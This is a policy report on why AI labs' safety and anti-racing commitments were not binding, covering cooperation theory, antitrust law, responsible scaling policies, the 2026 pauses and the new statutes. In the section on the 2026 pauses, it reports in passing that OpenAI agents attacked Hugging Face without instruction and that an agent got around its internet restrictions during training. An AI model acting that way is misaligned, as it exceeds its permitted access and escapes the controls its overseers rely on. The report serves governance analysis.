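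A national wealth fund that invested only in its own country's companies might reduce the rivalry between them, but it might also give the government a larger financial stake in beating foreign ones.

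## Why did none of the four become binding?

Three of the four promises most likely never became binding because they were not written for a court to enforce, and no government pressed for anything stronger until 2025. The Windfall Clause was written for a court to enforce, but it failed because no company signed it. Distrust, poor ways of checking compliance and competition law would have made a binding promise harder to write, but there is little evidence that any of them stopped a company from making one. The need for outside capital did weaken OpenAI's promises, but only from 2019.

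### The four promises side by side

A promise can bind a company only if somebody else can tell when the duty arises and has the power to insist on it.

| Commitment | Who promised | To whom | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's tenets | Member organisations | Each other and the public | Nothing specific | Nobody | Nobody |
| Asilomar Principle 5 | Individual signatories | Nobody in particular | Nothing specific | Nobody | Nobody |
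| Assist clause | OpenAI | The public | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | OpenAI | California can enforce publication of the Charter, and perhaps use of its principles |
| Windfall Clause | No company so far | A distributor | Annual profit above a set share of world product | The distributor, presumably from the company's accounts | The distributor, in court |

The Windfall Clause has a good answer in every column except the one for who promised.

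### Norms and obligations

The Partnership's tenets and the Asilomar principles only describe how people who build AI should behave. They don't specify any event that would oblige a particular company to act at a particular time. Joining the Partnership required no legally binding promises. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) reports that the Partnership's staff at the time wrote guidance with "coalitions of the willing" among the members, asked the public for comments and published the result as best practice, without a formal vote. This process may produce good advice, but it leaves no record of which companies have accepted it.

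The assist clause and the Windfall Clause both describe obligations, since each specifies a condition and what the company must do once it is met. But OpenAI's assist clause was hard to enforce because OpenAI did not make the promise to anyone who could sue. In 2018, OpenAI could have made a stronger commitment by signing a contract with another laboratory or adding a provision to its certificate of incorporation. From 2019, the operating agreement of its commercial arm partly strengthened the commitment by putting the Charter's principles ahead of profit, but no rival laboratory was a party to that agreement.

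Weak design therefore explains three of the four cases well, but not the fourth, because *The Windfall Clause* devotes much of its length to making the commitment enforceable. It also leaves open why the other three commitments took such weak forms. At Asilomar, each principle needed the support of 90% of participants, which pushed the wording towards vagueness. The Partnership and OpenAI had no such rule, so they must have chosen weak forms either because of what a stronger promise would have required them to give up or because nobody made them consider one.

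### What cooperation needs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, looked for the conditions under which companies would take care voluntarily. They treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each believes it will do better by not cooperating. Companies cooperate, in their sense, when they keep investment in safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level, and they can still compete on everything else.

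Suppose a company gets 10 if it and its rival both take care and 4 if both cut corners. If only one of them cuts corners, that one gets 8 and the careful one gets 0. The company puts the probability that its rival will take care at *p*. Each of the paper's five factors changes one of these numbers.

| Factor | What makes cooperation more likely | Number it changes |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the rival will take care | *p* |
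| Shared upside | More to gain when both take care | 10 |
| Low exposure | Less to lose by being the only careful one | 0 |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by being the only careless one | 8 |
| Shared downside | A worse result when both are careless | 4 |

Taking care is the better choice if 10*p* is more than 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so the company needs to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will take care too. If being the only careful one were worth 3 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one-third. But if being the only careless one were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would do better by cutting corners whatever its rival did.

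The Partnership worked mainly on trust, which helps in the original example but not when careless winners get 12. A race for AGI may be closer to the second case if the winner takes most of the prize. A windfall agreement would change the payoffs directly, but Askell and colleagues mention that possibility only in a footnote. They quote the assist clause as an example of how companies might avoid a harmful race, and they cite the Asilomar principles as a way for competitors to learn that they share a concern. They write that the principles "commit the many signatories to arms race avoidance", which overstates a text that says what teams "should" do, though they concede that such statements were still abstract.

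Their analysis also shows why a promise about the last stage of a race is especially difficult. When companies deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to behave well because the others can retaliate later. If one breakthrough could put a company far ahead for good, the others may never be able to retaliate. OpenAI wrote the assist clause for this stage.

The emails between OpenAI's founders leave little doubt that trust was low. But distrust is normally a reason to sign a contract, because a court can enforce it. Poor conditions for cooperation therefore help explain why nonbinding promises did little to restrain anyone, but are a weaker explanation for why the promises stayed nonbinding. The theory is also hard to refute in this case, since nobody has measured how much the laboratories trusted each other or what they expected to gain by cutting corners. Askell and colleagues themselves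 warn that the first company to market does not always have an advantage, and that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can become self-fulfilling.

### Checking and punishing

A contract about safety needs terms that an outsider can check. Miles Brundage returned to this problem with a larger group in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which is about how developers can earn trust by making "verifiable claims". These are claims, for example about safety or privacy, backed by evidence that other people can assess. The group added that verifiable claims are not enough by themselves and that the existence and enforcement of relevant laws also matter greatly.

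Most of the promises in the first table do not meet this standard. An outsider could test whether a company ran particular trials before a release, but not whether it cooperates to avoid cutting corners. Hua and Belfield discuss several tools that would help, including third-party audits, logs of how developers built and tested a system, records of the computing power a project used, and rewards for people who find safety problems. Even with full access, an inspector might not have known what to conclude. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the ability to identify and measure the expected harms of a particular system was extremely limited.

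They also give an example in which weak verification did discourage a binding agreement. Some participants in the debate over lethal autonomous weapons cited the difficulty of monitoring such weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules. This helps explain why Asilomar's Principle 18, on weapons, did not become binding, but there is no similar evidence about Principle 5.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled what happens when breaking a safety promise is penalised. Two teams race through about 100 rounds of development. In each round, a team can work safely at speed 1, which slightly lowers its payoff, or unsafely at a higher speed (1.5 in the main example), which doesn't. The team that finishes first wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A winner that worked unsafely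 may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Strategies spread through a population of 100 teams, as teams tend to copy others that are doing better.

At a speed of 1.5, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster as follows:

| Risk of disaster from unsafe work | What is best for the teams together | What they do without promises or penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
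| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Only the middle range of risk needs a remedy. This example uses a risk of 60% and a prize of 1, and leaves out the small sums that teams earn and spend along the way. In the model, the value of progress is proportional to its speed, so an unsafe win is worth 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. Two safe teams get 0.5 each, and two unsafe teams get 0.3 each. If only one team is unsafe, it gets 0.6 and the safe team gets nothing. Each team therefore prefers to be unsafe whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were safe.

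Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other in advance to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree. A team that refuses may take risks without punishment, but teams that promise conditionally will then work unsafely too. If a team promises and cheats, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does so also slows itself.

When punishment was effective and placed little burden on the punisher, teams that kept their promises and punished cheats did best in the lower part of the middle range of risk. In the upper part of that range, safe teams prevailed without needing a promise. When the risk was low, honest risk-takers prevailed, whereas punishing every unsafe team, including those that had promised nothing, suppressed beneficial risk-taking. The researchers conclude that voluntary promises with penalties can work better than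 a blanket penalty when nobody knows in advance how dangerous a technology will be.

Cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher too much. Suppose a careful team moves at a speed of 1 and a cheat at 1.5. If punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the careful team by 0.3, the careful team wins, moving at 0.7 against the cheat's 0.5. If punishment slows both by 1, the careful team stops while the cheat keeps going. An outside institution can punish the cheat without slowing the careful team, but the penalty still has to be large enough. A penalty of 0.5 only brings the cheat down to the careful team's speed, and the results were weaker at that level.

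A promise can make matters worse if there is no penalty for breaking it. At a risk of 60%, an openly reckless team gets a payoff of 0.3 against a team that works safely only if both promise to, because the other team becomes reckless too. A team that makes the promise and breaks it gets 0.6, because the other team goes on working safely. Asilomar's Principle 5 and the Partnership's tenets carried no penalty beyond embarrassment, so a company that believed its rivals were following them could have exploited that.

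Punishment is easier in the model than in reality. Cheating becomes visible after a single round, and the victim can slow the cheat down, which no laboratory could have done to Google in 2017. Han and colleagues suggest targeting the cheat's public reputation instead. A disaster in the model also harms only the team that caused it, whereas "Racing to the Precipice", which introduced the original racing model, warns of one that harms everyone. In that case, safe work would be best for society at much lower levels of risk, and the case for letting honest risk-takers go unpunished would be much weaker.

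Han and colleagues say their approach needs less legal machinery than the Windfall Clause because ordinary contracts could enforce a safety agreement. This is doubtful because a judge can find a company's profit in its accounts but would need experts to decide whether it had developed a system safely, and the experts might disagree.

The difficulty of verifying compliance is a good reason to doubt that Principle 5 or the assist clause could have worked as a contract. But no company signed the Windfall Clause, even though it depended on profit, which is one of the easiest things about a company to check, so better verification alone would not have been enough.

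### What competition law allows

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the American counterpart. Hua and Belfield, who focus on EU law, explain that it covers American companies with customers in Europe and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. They expect cooperation that raises concerns in the EU to raise similar concerns in the United States. Companies can break the law by reaching an agreement they never carry out.

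A restrictive agreement is still lawful in the EU if the companies can prove that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction goes no further than necessary, and that it does not eliminate competition. Proving a benefit from less racing would be hard, because competition law is generally based on the assumption that racing gives consumers better products. The companies would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe.

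A joint slowdown carries the most obvious legal risk. Any company is free to slow its own research, but according to Hua and Belfield it may break the law if it coordinates the timing or method with a rival. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that in the United States a joint slowdown could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US statute that protects some joint research, would help only partly.

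American specialists disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever the motive. He thinks the laboratories should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases only as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks such agreements fall under a doctrine that permits restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration.

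The assist clause is lawful if only OpenAI makes it. It could become unlawful if other developers adopted it too, because public announcements can amount to an agreement when competitors learn from them what the others will do. The European Commission took this preliminary view of shipping lines that had announced future price rises. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade its competitors to adopt the clause. This is sound legal advice, but it would keep OpenAI from seeking the matching promises that would have made the clause much more useful.

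Carrying out the clause would be even riskier. Joint research raises the most concern when both companies could have developed the product alone, they are close to launching it, and their remaining rivals are weak. OpenAI's typical condition for helping another project was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so at least the second of these conditions would be met. When Hua and Belfield wrote, the EU automatically exempted some joint research, but in existing markets the partners' combined share could not exceed 25%, and a leading developer and its helper might well exceed that. They also describe a "catch-22" in which an agreement that preserves more competition is more likely to be lawful but does less to slow the race. OpenAI would be safest if it decided on its own to move its researchers into safety work, which would also be a much smaller sacrifice than most readers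 of the Charter would expect.

Shared safety standards are the easiest form of cooperation to defend under competition law. EU law usually treats standards as good for competition if the process for setting them is open, everyone can use them on fair terms and companies remain free not to follow them. The Partnership's guidance met most of these conditions, although Hua and Belfield wanted the Partnership to publish a clearer account of its procedure. They saw more risk in norms that would require developers to withhold research altogether.

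A standard also must not prevent companies from exceeding it. According to Clubic, European carmakers worked together on reducing emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. It would therefore be much safer legally for two laboratories to agree on a minimum set of tests than to agree not to exceed it.

The Windfall Clause raises few competition-law problems, because a contract between a company and a charitable trust is not an agreement between competitors. The risk arises if companies first agree with each other that all will sign, since each might then limit its sales to avoid the payments. Yet in the model by Bova and colleagues, the clause reduces racing only if every competitor signs. Hua and Belfield think, however, that a regulator would have trouble proving that an agreement to sign was likely to harm competition.

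Competition law thus restricted statements by a single company and optional standards the least, and these are what OpenAI and the Partnership produced. The match suggests that the law may have influenced them, but the Charter and the founders' statements at the Partnership's launch contain no sign that fear of antitrust law shaped their wording. The law also allowed some binding commitments, such as a contract between a company and a charity, which would have required no contact with a rival.

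### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

The legal question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for "pacing", or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

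Altman supported pacing but said OpenAI did not believe "we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting to earn the public's confidence, The Free Press Journal reported. His colleague Chris Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

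Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they were talking about different things. Altman's examples were independent auditors and "safety cases", in which OpenAI sets out why a training run is safe before it begins. A company can do both without coordinating with competitors. Amodei wanted competitors to discuss how fast they would all develop AI, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

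The companies remained interested in an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies were trying to protect themselves from new competitors. According to Clubic, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

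Other officials were more welcoming but also saw no need for a new law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. But as Mondaq points out, that statement may not settle whether competitors can coordinate the pace of development or release dates.

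The laboratories' fear of scrutiny, which Lawfare describes, is harder to dispel without official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines describing which collaborations were safe, but withdrew them in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, published after the comment period closed in May, reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not yet issued one.

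This dispute is better evidence about 2026 than about the four earlier commitments. It shows that executives who want a joint slowdown regard antitrust law as a real obstacle. The Partnership's founders and the Charter did not propose a joint slowdown, so antitrust law posed much less risk to them.

### The price of keeping a promise

A promise to step aside or share profits becomes more expensive as a company becomes more valuable. OpenAI had no shareholders in April 2018. According to Clubic, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially in the summer of 2026 to sell shares to the public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. If a company worth $1 trillion had a one-in-ten chance of having to give up half its value under an assist clause, the promise would cost its shareholders an expected $50 billion.

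A later rise in costs cannot explain why the Partnership and the Asilomar principles were not binding, because both texts were weak from the start. Amazon, Google and the Partnership's other founders were already rich in 2016 and did not need outside investors to pay for AI research, and Asilomar's signatories were individuals. Rising costs may still have made the companies less willing to strengthen the texts.

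The explanation fits OpenAI much better, because OpenAI needed billions of dollars. According to Amodei, Microsoft obtained its veto over mergers when it invested in 2019. His account is the most direct evidence that the need for capital weakened any of the four commitments. OpenAI also gave up its cap on investors' profits in its 2025 restructuring.

But a developer could make a binding promise and still raise a great deal of money, at least while any loss to investors looked distant. Investors put money into OpenAI despite its operating agreement, perhaps because they thought the Charter's principles would never cost them anything.

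Rising rewards are a plausible reason the Windfall Clause never became binding, since signing costs the most for the companies most likely to owe money under it, but nobody has confirmed this. No leading developer has publicly explained why it did not sign, and some may never have seriously considered signing.

### What governments asked for

Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI in 2019 from governments, industry bodies or international standards organisations. They thought this was understandable, because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, companies could move to another country, and slow rulemaking might not keep up with it. Badly designed rules could even increase the danger.

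The lack of regulation mattered because voluntary schemes seem to work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues note that the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has a weaker reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. They suggest that the nuclear scheme may do better because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. They also think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety mostly because regulation, liability and market pressure make selling unsafe products expensive.

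None of the four commitments had legal backing. The Partnership's founders said they did not intend to lobby policymakers, and California endorsed the Asilomar principles without giving them legal force. As far as the public record shows, no government required OpenAI to adopt the assist clause or asked a developer to sign the Windfall Clause.

The best evidence that government pressure would have worked is OpenAI's restructuring, which needed the cooperation of two attorneys general. In response to their demands, OpenAI accepted commitments that California can enforce in court, although these protect its mission far better than they protect the assist clause. This is the clearest exception among the four, but one case does not prove that other companies would have given way. Companies might have fought any serious demand, and it is easy to say in hindsight that governments could have done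 more.

Some executives now make a similar argument. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei writes that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective way to pace development, because it also covers companies that will not cooperate voluntarily. The magazine objects that heavy rules would favour rich, established companies such as his. That is a fair concern about who would bear a law's costs, but it applies less to a rule that covers only the few largest developers. A law would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies can obey the same statute without making agreements with each other.

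## Did more specific promises after 2020 hold better?

Companies kept some of the more specific promises they made after 2020, mostly where doing so demanded little of them or was good for business. But OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their safety policies because of what competitors might do. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival was careless, and in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so vagueness was only part of the problem with the earlier commitments. Both companies slowed down voluntarily in late 2026, but outsiders' power to punish a company for ignoring its own safety rules comes mainly from new statutes.

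### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

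Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every test. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI did best, passing 25 of the 30 tests (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%.

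Companies did not do best on the most precise commitments, which suggests that vague wording was not the main reason they fell short. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, although that commitment is fairly precise. The average score for paying outsiders to report flaws in a company's systems was 34%, although it is easy to tell whether a company does this. By contrast, every company described what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The eight companies that made audio or visual models also scored well (84%) on labelling AI-generated content. Cost and commercial benefit seem to explain these results better than precision does.

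Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the other five companies could not have raised it that high, since none of them passed all three tests.)

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences against theft. The study also cannot show whether the companies would have behaved the same way without promising anything. Wang and colleagues blame ambiguous wording in the commitments for much of the disagreement between the two scorers.

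The commitments did little about racing. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company catching up with the leaders had no obligations under it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version committed a company to slowing down or waiting for a rival to finish testing.

Six of the companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. These six had the highest scores, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the rest. The Forum publishes technical reports that may help its members keep their promises. But its members were also among the richest companies in the study, so they might have scored well without it.

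The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to addressing racing. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. This promise did not depend on what rivals did, but each company set its own limit, and there was no penalty for exceeding it.

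### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing and controlling models with dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

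OpenAI's reason was that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can help. This argument is reasonable for misuse, because criminals who can already get help with a weapon from one company's model lose little when another company's model refuses. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled AI system adds to the danger from the first.

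Under the assist clause, OpenAI would stop competing if a careful rival succeeded. Under the 2025 provision, by contrast, it could respond to a careless rival by taking fewer precautions. OpenAI decides whether either condition is met. Altman took a firmer position in September 2026, when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI could still argue that relaxing a safeguard under its own rules is not reckless.

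Anthropic's original promise was much more demanding. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The promise was partly meant to make the company build those protections quickly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea, calls such policies "forcing functions", because a company that cannot train its next model without certain protections has a strong reason to build them.

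This promise had most of what the Asilomar principles lacked, including a triggering condition and a clear duty to stop. But Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main justification was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, so the company would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

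One objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is also when Anthropic is now least likely to pause. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" in its announcement of version 3.0 (2026). The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

But the racing model gives some support to promises that depend on what rivals do. Suppose two teams are at enmity 1, one leads by 0.2, and both promise a minimum safety level of 0.5. If both keep the promise, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 30%. If the leader would keep its promise whatever happened, the runner-up could win by dropping just below 0.5. But if the leader can see the drop and lower its own safety in time, the runner-up gains nothing by cheating.

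This works only if the leader knows what the runner-up is doing. If the leader wrongly believes that the runner-up has cheated, both may abandon the minimum. The leader's safety then falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 30% to 80%. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

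### The pauses of 2026

The idea of agreeing on a slower pace predated 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. It described an international authority that could inspect systems and support such an agreement, but none was created.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for returning to the idea. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

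He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators working inside them the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone. Altman said OpenAI would match it. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any particular policy.

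This exchange supports Amodei's theory that a company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. He claims recruitment contributes to this. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. But matching a promise is easier than keeping it, and Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

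OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later in September. The Press Trust of India reported the pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

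The delay is less impressive given an estimate in the same report, by the evaluation group METR, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that made no progress for six weeks but worked at double speed for the rest of the year would still advance about 1.8 times as far as it had the year before.

Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, and investors might react differently to a year's delay, but the rise is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any restraint.

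No outsider could have forced either company to slow down, and none can now stop either from speeding up again. The pauses also show that a company's written promises are a poor guide to its behaviour. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but in November it delayed a model even though no rival is known to have agreed to do the same.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that its controls worked. Each also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor and to appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee the whole system.

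The Accord improves on the Partnership's tenets by specifying who should check each company. It also covers training, whereas many earlier promises applied mainly to finished products. But it does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can apparently choose its own auditor, and if the auditor finds a serious problem, the company must make sure it is fixed but does not have to stop training.

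Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is not legally binding. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the Accord's text. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and they agree to meet to set standards and best practices. These meetings might lead to a shared minimum level of safety. However, the Accord does not mention slowing down, and Trump had already rejected Amodei's proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever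 wins AI wins".

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI both published plans for making developers show they had adequate safeguards before building more powerful models. Amodei wanted Congress to require this, while OpenAI wanted the industry to agree on shared standards.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks of their models, including those they train and use only internally.
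- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside every leading developer.
- A developer would have to wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. If a developer takes four months to build each model and relies on the previous model to do so, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to six months and cut output from three new models a year to two. The effect would be smaller in practice because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

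Anthropic plans to test a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In the same example, that would lengthen the cycle by about two weeks. The difference illustrates Amodei's case for legislation, which is that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but if all developers must wait equally long, their relative positions hardly change. He also warned that the public could be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary commitments.

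OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, the first of which would focus on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces. OpenAI has agreed to publish its own progress on this measure, even though competitors could learn from it.

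A shared measure would help developers see how close their rivals were to a threshold, but perplexity has serious weaknesses in that role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. It also does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

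OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Asilomar Principle 5 has much the same gaps, though its language is less technical. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and A News reports that OpenAI asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. This statement is stronger than anything in OpenAI's April 2026 principles, but the company would again judge its own conduct.

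Amodei's plan would bind companies if Congress passed it, but it was only an outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts thought the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and promoted a bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had written to do so. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

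### What the statutes enforce

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights, but the state does not prescribe how to do any of these things.

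Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can take the company to court if it skips the test. Without the law, the company would face little more than bad publicity. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

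SB 53 therefore makes a company's promise legally binding, which no earlier voluntary commitment did without the company's consent. But a company that no longer wants to carry out the test can rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could presumably have dropped a pledge to pause in the same way. A framework might also let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does, and the state would then be enforcing a framework that includes that exception.

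Companies can also leave their most ambitious promises out of the document they submit under the law. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He sees this as evidence that a company may submit one document for the law and use a different one "for real". The reason may be innocent, since lawyers would advise any company not to turn a hopeful goal into a legal duty. But the more promises a company leaves out of the legal document, the fewer can be enforced under SB 53.

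New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act add further duties.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main duty for leading developers | Publish and follow their own safety framework | Much the same, plus registration with the state | Assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models |
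| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
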